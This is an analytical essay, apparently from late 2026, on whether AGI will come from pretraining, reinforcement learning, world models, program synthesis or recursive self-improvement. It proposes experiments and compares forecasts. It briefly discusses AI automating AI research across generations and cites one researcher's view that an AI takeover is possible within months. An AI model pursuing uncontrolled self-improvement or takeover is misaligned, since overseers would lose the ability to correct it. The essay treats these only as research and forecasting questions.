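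A model can get much better at solving a problem while its loss barely falls, because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose one token in 10,000 expresses the key idea of a solution, and a better model raises its probability from one in a million to one in ten. The model can now find the idea, but its average loss falls by only about 0.001. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount.

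### Why the loss began to fall faster

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell slowly for most of 2022 to 2025. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses, excluding OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. According to 机器之心, METR considers a speedup of anywhere from four to ten times plausible and notes that capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much.

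Ordinary scaling would have produced diminishing gains instead of a sudden acceleration. Under standard scaling laws, each doubling of computing power removes a fixed fraction of the loss above a floor. If a doubling removes 5% and the loss is 0.40 above the floor, the first doubling lowers it by 0.020, the second by 0.019 and the tenth by less than 0.013. A sudden acceleration requires either much faster growth in computing power or better methods.

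gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that requires no help from AI. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply that backlog of ideas and use chips it had accumulated in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, long enough for a large training run of three to four months.

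Anthropic's data make it possible to check this explanation. In December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki by publishing the company's own losses, which 机器之心 lists:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
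| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses are not comparable with OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Rates of change are a little easier to compare. Anthropic's loss fell by about 7% a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 18% a year until November. OpenAI's fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by nearly 20% a year afterwards.

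The two companies therefore ended up at a similar pace, and OpenAI's acceleration looks larger mainly because its earlier progress was slow. A backlog would produce this pattern. But gw's explanation covers only OpenAI, and Anthropic's pace also more than doubled, though Anthropic's figures rest on very few models in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artifact of measurement. One reason is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code might exaggerate their general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 openly available models and found that code, web pages and miscellaneous text gave much the same results, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that check on its models.

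Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact but mentions two further weaknesses. OpenAI's test sample is small, and the company may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the same file goes from 1,000 tokens to 950 and the model predicts it equally well, the loss per token rises from 0.900 to 0.947. Such a change could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed how it splits text again.

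The size of training runs does not seem to be the main cause of growth in capability at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations each to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan attributes most of that growth to better algorithms. Computing power still matters for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

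Pretraining may not be a separate route, because AI now does part of the research that produces better algorithms. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that AI would contribute to them. A model could then reach AGI by learning only to predict text, even though the research behind it depended on recursive self-improvement. Synthetic data can also bring feedback into pretraining, as when developers train a model on model-written proofs that a checker has approved.

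### Could prediction be enough?

In principle, prediction alone could match skilled people at any work they write down in full. A perfect predictor could continue a legal brief by an excellent lawyer exactly as that lawyer would.

However, published text leaves out most of the thinking behind it. A mathematician may spend a month between two lines of a proof, but a model that predicts text has to produce the second line immediately. Reinforcement learning on reasoning teaches the model to write out some of the missing thought before it gives the next line. Pachocki reports that reasoning in words does not lower a model's loss, so pretraining loss doesn't measure this benefit. Some skills, such as running a tense meeting, also hardly appear in text.

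GPT-4.5 is the nearest thing to a public test. It had the best base model of its time but only light training afterwards, and it scored below o1 and o3. Kaplan uses this comparison to argue that a limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. No company has released a 2026 base model with similarly light training, so outsiders don't know how well one would do. Pachocki says models with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But OpenAI also trained those models with reinforcement learning.

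Ivanov tried to separate the two contributions in 19 open models released from January 2025 to July 2026. He predicted each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. By this estimate, 52% of progress (35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in loss, and the rest came with lower loss. All 19 were reasoning models, though, so we can't tell from it what lower loss would achieve without reasoning training. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

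Kaplan expects that developers facing a limit on loss would start with smaller base models and train them harder with reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. The names of the stages would then be a poor guide to what a model had learned from.

### World models

Yann LeCun wants systems to learn mainly by predicting what happens in the world. A world model takes an observation, such as a frame of video, and predicts what will follow if the system takes a certain action. In LeCun's design, an encoder E first turns each observation into a compact description, and a predictor P works only with those descriptions. Training reduces

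error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

Here x is the system's current observation, a is the action and y is its next observation. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, but an encoder that gave every scene the same description would also reduce the error to zero. One way to prevent this is to compute E(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

To act, the system predicts the results of many sequences of actions and picks the sequence that ends closest to its goal. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, was trained on over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta used it to control robot arms in laboratories absent from its training data, giving it pictures of the goal. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts.

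Sixty-two hours is very little practice, which supports LeCun's view that a system with a good representation needs little training to learn new skills. But the tasks were very simple. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun still described AI that understands the real world as the next generation. The leading general systems at the end of 2026 are language models.

World models are the most independent of these alternatives. They learn from what actually happened, so raters' mistakes don't limit them, and they need neither rewards nor self-improvement. LeCun advises researchers to use reinforcement learning as little as possible, mainly to correct the model when a plan turns out badly.

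But a world model predicts consequences without determining which ones are good. A picture can specify where a cup should go, but not what it means to run a hospital well. LeCun's proposed architecture includes built-in costs and a trained "critic" that estimates future costs, much as AlphaZero's value output estimates who will win. For complex work, the critic would need good feedback, so this route would still have to find a source of it.

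Developers can also combine the two approaches. Dreamer, a program by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, learned a world model of the video game Minecraft and trained inside that model with reinforcement learning. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the game without human examples or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks. Its success supports the claim that AI should learn from rewards and its own simulated experience.

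### Searching for programs

Program synthesis looks for an explicit program that reproduces a set of examples. A common rule is to prefer the program with the smallest total of

length of the program + length of the corrections it still needs

Program synthesis shares Pachocki's goal of compression but stores what it learns as readable rules. For example, a list of the first thousand square numbers takes thousands of digits, but a program that multiplies each number by itself takes one line. The program reproduces the list without corrections and also gives the millionth square exactly.

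Finding the program is the hard part. With 50 possible operations, there are about 10^17 programs of ten steps. If a neural network gives the right operation a probability of one half at each step, finding the right program takes about 1,000 attempts on average. DreamCoder, a research system from 2021, trained such a network on programs it had already found and on problems it made up. It also stored useful pieces of its solutions as new operations. DreamCoder is also an example of self-improvement, because it produced its own training data and used the examples as the verifier.

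Language models have since become the usual way to guide program synthesis. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle in the first ARC-AGI set and keep those that reproduced the examples. This solved half of a public test set, far more than GPT-4o could solve by answering directly. Chollet founded a startup called Ndea in 2025 to pursue AGI through program synthesis guided by neural networks.

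General-purpose models have since caught up on these puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98.5% on the first set and 95.0% on the second. Astra tends to turn ARC-AGI-3's games into compact rules, which suggests that a language model can learn to build symbolic models when they are useful.

Program synthesis has worked best when a language model proposes programs and the computer checks them. RLVR uses the same kind of check, so this form of program synthesis is a variant of the claim that the road to general intelligence runs through superhuman feedback and self-improvement, even if the model doesn't train on the results. A purely symbolic search would be an alternative, but it has not come close to the breadth of language models. Program synthesis also needs examples of correct results, which are scarce for work such as management or negotiation.

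### Learning without human data

Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's startup, plans to apply AlphaZero's way of learning without any pretraining on human text. This is an alternative to today's language models, but it relies entirely on feedback and self-improvement because the system starts with no human knowledge.

The evidence for the approach comes from earlier programs, not from a general system built by the company. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind built programs that mastered board games. In 2025 they also gave a small example of AI improving the way AI learns, by showing that a computer could discover a better rule for reinforcement learning. They let many agents learn in different environments and adjusted the rule according to how well the agents did. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games.

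DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, shows how hard it can be to learn without human examples. Players of this war game choose among roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step, and random play almost never leads to a sensible strategy. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, and DeepMind found that it was much weaker without that data.

Starting without human data raises another difficulty for AGI in the sense used here. People settled by convention what a French word means and which clauses a court will enforce, so an agent can't derive these things from logic or physics the way it can derive winning Go moves from the rules. It can learn them only from people or from what they have written. An agent that spent years among people could pick up conventions that way, but it would still be getting human data, only more slowly. Starting without human data may work well for discovering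 new mathematics or physics, but an agent meant to match lawyers and managers would be giving up the most efficient source of what they know.

### Material from pretraining, direction from feedback

According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. This account fits the language-model results better than crediting one stage alone. OpenAI likewise attributes GPT-6 Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. But "access" may be too weak a word, since the experiments with invented functions suggest that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine skills.

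The two stages help each other. A better base model succeeds more often on hard problems, so reinforcement learning has more successes to reinforce. This makes it impossible to give each stage a fixed share of the credit. Suppose a model's success rate on some test depends on both as follows:

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Older base model | 10% | 30% |
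| Newer base model | 20% | 60% |

If the better base model comes first, pretraining adds 10 points and reinforcement learning then adds 40. If reinforcement learning comes first, it adds 20 points and pretraining then adds 30. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 measures what reinforcement learning added to one base model, but reinforcement learning could add more or less to the much better base models of 2026.

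On this view, AI needs some feedback in practice, but the feedback doesn't have to be superhuman. As base models improve, more of the task becomes choosing among good answers they can already produce, and skilled people can often recognize work that is as good as their own. The case that superhuman feedback is necessary is strongest for long projects, where even experts may recognize a good decision only years later, too late to guide training.

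## Observations and experiments that would decide between the views

Each of the five premises predicts results that its critics don't expect:

| Premise | Expected if it is true | Expected if it is false | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human feedback limits the learner | Copies of a model trained on human ratings level off below copies trained on better signals | The copies end up equally good | The better signal may come with more data or computing |
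| 2. Better signals exist, or people can build them | A judge predicts real outcomes better than experts do, even for answers written to please it | Its advantage disappears once a model trains against it | The measured outcome may not be the real goal |
| 3. Training creates new ability | The trained model reliably solves problems that the base model fails in millions of attempts | The base model catches up, given enough attempts and good prompts | Leaked answers, or a base model that doesn't know what to do |
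| 4. The gains compound | Each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did | Speedups shrink as the easy ideas run out | More chips, or a one-time jump |
| 5. The gains extend to general ability | Training only on checkable tasks brings law, management and prose to a professional standard | Those skills improve only when developers train them directly | Undisclosed training, or judges who reward style |

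Many finished experiments fit either view because the models had already been trained on most of what people have written. One remedy is to restrict their training data.

### Models that have read nothing recent

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he calls this the "Einstein Test" and says a system able to pass it "would be AGI".

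The test doesn't work on an ordinary model, because its training data includes relativity. Renaming the quantities doesn't always hide the theory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on five disputes, three from history and two made up. In each, the model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. It was right in 87% of trials with the original names, but in only 48%, no better than guessing, when the researchers renamed every quantity. It still chose relativity every time, because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory whatever letters are used.

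Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the sceptics' prediction about general relativity in *LLMs can't jump*. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly work out the theory's consequences from Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of arriving at the assumptions. Hassabis's 1911 cutoff doesn't test this very well, because the training data could include special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, and his 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. A cutoff before 1905 would leave more of the invention to the model.

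Several groups have built such models. The last column is a standard estimate, six times the parameters times the tokens, and assumes that training used each token once:

| Model | Text from before | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10^20 |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | 8 × 10^20 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 2 × 10^21 |
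| talkie | 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10^22 |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has run the nearest thing to an Einstein test so far. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics texts without working out how the phenomena were related. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* records that Hla also applied reinforcement learning to a pre-1900 model. Another version, *GPT-1905*, covers Planck's early work but not special relativity.

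In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tried something easier than relativity. They showed models trained on nothing written after 1930 a few Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, which only just counts as composition, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

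These tests have three main confounds:

- *Leaks.* Misdated documents and modern introductions to old books get past the filters. talkie knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If one token in a million comes from after the cutoff, a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 260,000 of them, enough for a long textbook on relativity.
- *Steering.* Suppose someone who knows the answer reads eight suggestions from a model, tells it which one to pursue, and does this ten times. That person has picked one route out of 8^10, or about a billion. Hla's prompts included the elevator thought experiment, which was an important step towards general relativity. A modern AI judge can steer too. Levine and colleagues had Claude rate talkie's answers during training, and an earlier version came out of it talking in listicles.
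- *Missing text.* talkie read mainly English, but much of the physics Einstein built on was in German. Scanning errors also waste data. With conventional scanning software, models learned only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe precautions against the first two. They limited the answers in TypewriterLM's instruction training to vocabulary from historical documents, and built a test of 2,344 events to check whether the model's knowledge stops at its cutoff.

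Scale is the biggest difficulty. talkie is the largest of these models, and Levine and colleagues planned to follow it with one at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They think they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like GPT-3.5, though an earlier cutoff would leave less text. But GPT-3.5 made no great discoveries with modern text either, so a historical model's failure at that level would be little evidence of what larger ones can do.

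Nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed Hassabis's test too. A model that fails it could therefore still be AGI in the sense used here, which only requires matching skilled people. A clean pass would refute the claim that language models never invent. A fairer test would use hundreds of smaller advances made after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions such as Sikorsky's helicopter, patented in 1935. If a model trained with reinforcement learning made many of these advances and its base model made almost none, that would strongly support premise 3.

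### A skill that pretraining never taught

To rule out leaks from the training data, researchers could train a small model from scratch on text about an invented system, describing ten basic operations and leaving out an eleventh. They would then use reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that need the missing operation. In some versions, the model could build that operation from two or three uses of the others. In some it would need a dozen, and in some the operation would be impossible to build from the others.

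If training only selects, the model should fail in every version. If training can teach composition, the model should succeed when the missing operation takes a few steps, and manage longer ones if easier problems lead up to them. Success with an operation that the other ten can't produce would mean that training can add more than combinations, though the first rewards would have to come from lucky guesses. The researchers should also check whether the new operation makes unrelated problems easier, as a useful concept would.

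The experiments with invented string functions and algebraic systems came close to this design, but both taught every basic operation first. One modern chip could train a model with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens in about an hour, so a university could run hundreds of variations of the full design. The results might not hold for models thousands of times larger.

A related experiment favors the sceptics. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. As 张 reports, the model arrived at a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. Mullainathan wants to judge such models on how simple their theories are and how much those theories explain, as well as on how well they predict. A follow-up could reward a model on all three criteria and test whether it then finds Newton's law of gravity.

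Invented worlds are also useful for testing models that are already trained, since nobody has written about those worlds. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) registered its plan in advance and published the prompts, the answers and the verdicts of two judges. More tests should work this way, because both camps have often explained a result only after seeing it.

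### Millions of attempts

A company could test premise 3 on the strongest systems by comparing a base model with its trained version on newly written problems. The useful problems are those that the trained model solves reliably and the base model has not yet solved. Most published comparisons used small models and stopped at 1,024 attempts. Three million failed attempts at a problem would be enough to rule out a success rate of one in a million. Making that many attempts at each of 50 problems would take 1.5 trillion tokens if answers average 10,000 tokens, and would cost $1.5 million at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

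There is also a cheaper check. Instead of waiting for the base model to succeed, researchers can take the trained model's answers and calculate how likely the base model was to write them:

base model's success rate = average of (correct × p_base / p_trained)

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each p is the probability that a model gives the whole answer. If the models differ only on five tokens, each of which the base model chooses one time in a hundred and the trained model almost always, the ratio of the base model's probability to the trained model's is about 10^−10, far too low to measure by sampling. The estimate misses solutions that only the base model would produce, and a few unusual answers can dominate the average, so it can't fully replace sampling. But a company could publish these figures without releasing either model.

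The main confound here is weak elicitation. A base model may fail a problem it could solve because it doesn't reason step by step or stop at the right point. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, making the base model begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the gain that reinforcement learning did. A fair comparison would give the base model well-chosen prompts and perhaps a short round of fine-tuning on its own correct answers, but not on a stronger model's solutions, which can teach it new methods. The company would also have to disclose which problems the other model was trained on, since near copies of the test problems would make that model look more inventive than it is.

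### The same computing, different feedback

Chess would be a good test of premise 1, because people of every level can compare two moves and an engine can do it better than any of them. Researchers would train three copies of one model, one on comparisons from club players, one on comparisons from grandmasters and one on comparisons from an engine, with the same number of comparisons and the same amount of computing for each. At an assumed $5 per grandmaster judgment, 100,000 of them would cost $500,000.

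If human feedback is a limit, the copy trained on club players' feedback should level off lowest and the copy trained on the engine's feedback highest, and more comparisons of the same kind shouldn't close the gaps. If the grandmasters' copy catches up with the engine's, that would count against the premise, at least for chess. The engine should indicate only which move is better. If it also gave exact scores, its copy could do best because the feedback contained more information, not because it was more accurate.

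Parts of this comparison have already been done. AlphaGo Zero beat a network that imitated experts, and researchers have trained models on rubrics with a weaker and a stronger AI grader. Neither experiment compared human ratings with superhuman ones under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues recommend separately measuring the model's ability, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of its tasks. Without these separate measurements, it is hard to tell why a run has stalled. A model with an accurate judge may stall because its tasks have become too easy, in which case it needs better tasks rather than a better judge.

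A fourth copy could start with no human games. This approach has already worked in games, but nobody has shown that it works for general ability. Ineffable Intelligence's plan is the most direct test, but its results will be hard to interpret unless the company discloses how it built its training environments. People who design a simulated laboratory choose its objects, instruments and rewards, and those choices can give the system a lot of human knowledge.

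### Research teams with and without AI

Testing premise 4 requires measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. The best design would randomly assign projects to teams with the newest model and teams without it, with the same number of chips for both. If the output of similar projects commonly varies by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, detecting a threefold speedup would take about 13 projects in each group, while detecting a 1.3-fold speedup would take about 230 in each. Only the smaller trial is practical, and a company that believes the model triples research speed won't want to withhold it from half its teams.

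Surveys can ask what researchers would give up instead. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, applies Greenblatt's formula for how labor and computing speed up research. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, losing it would hurt as much as losing 91% of the chips for experiments:

7^0.55 × 0.09^0.45 ≈ 1

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing they would give up to keep the newest models. The median answer was 30%, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But researchers who gave up the newest models would still have had GPT-5.2, an older model. The survey therefore measures only what the newer models add, and the total speedup from AI must be larger.

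One figure redacted from METR's report on Anthropic is the growth rate of the company's computing for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if this computing grew to twice its usual trend, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He thinks such growth is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Anthropic could settle whether it happened by publishing the growth rate.

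None of this would show that the gains compound. Liu and colleagues separate an agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it, and point out that a better agent isn't necessarily a better improver. A direct test would repeat *RSI Arena* over several generations, with each new model training the next and the budget, data and human help held fixed. If the third generation gains as much as the second did, the gains are at least not shrinking. The computing would be cheap at the original limit of 1,000 GPU-hours per agent, but the models built within that limit were too weak to take over the research. A meaningful test would need a leading company's newest models and full-sized training runs.

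### Forecasts as bets

Forecasters have attached dates to some of these disagreements. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in response to METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which goes well beyond AGI as defined here. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

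They used several methods:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speedup per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
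| Extending staff reports of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since the methods rely heavily on METR's report and on Anthropic's own figures. The full model had also just badly underestimated the speedup. Lifland and colleagues estimate that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it used to be because of AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) relied partly on how quickly the speedup in coding was growing.

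These forecasts rely on premises 4 and 5. They have little bearing on premise 1, since AI could automate research whether or not human feedback limits it. Tadepalli disputes the reliance on premise 5. He argues that METR's report concerns only AI research, and that going from there to automating every other kind of work may depend on data from outside the field. He also points to Google DeepMind, whose public models have caught up even though its results on research automation look less dramatic than Anthropic's.

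Other forecasts vary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 into a testable statement and gave that statement about a 6% chance of being true.

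| Date | Outcome | Whose forecast it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | No powerful AI | Anthropic's |
| Mid-2027 | AI's contribution to the pace of progress is still only about 1.7 times | The AI Futures Project's |
| End of 2027 | The best human researchers without AI are still worth more than AI alone | The AI Futures Project's |
| End of 2027 | AI beats top experts at virtually everything | Tadepalli's |
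| End of 2028 | Nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher | Mowshowitz's |
| End of 2030 | No superintelligence | Patel's |

A single missed date wouldn't do much to decide between the views. If one person gives a 70% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 and another gives 45%, its failure to arrive is only 1.8 times as likely on the second view (55% against 30%). Measurements taken in the meantime are more useful. A reply in the online discussion *q1 2026 timelines update* lists some that would shift the forecasts, including solid studies of how much AI speeds up coding, and revenue from AI coding that approaches the combined income of all software engineers.

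Past forecasts provide some evidence against both views. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found most of them too slow. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected a score of 32% on the benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. The AI Futures Project's scenario, however, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The worst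 underestimates concerned mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so these errors are weak evidence that forecasts about management or law will also prove too slow.

If AGI arrives in 2027, we won't be able to tell the cause from its arrival alone, because the companies are improving pretraining, reinforcement learning and automated research all at once. We would learn more from a gap between the automation of AI research and AGI. If AI takes over AI research but skilled lawyers and managers are still clearly better than AI at their own jobs two years later, premise 4 could still be true, but there would be strong evidence against premise 5.
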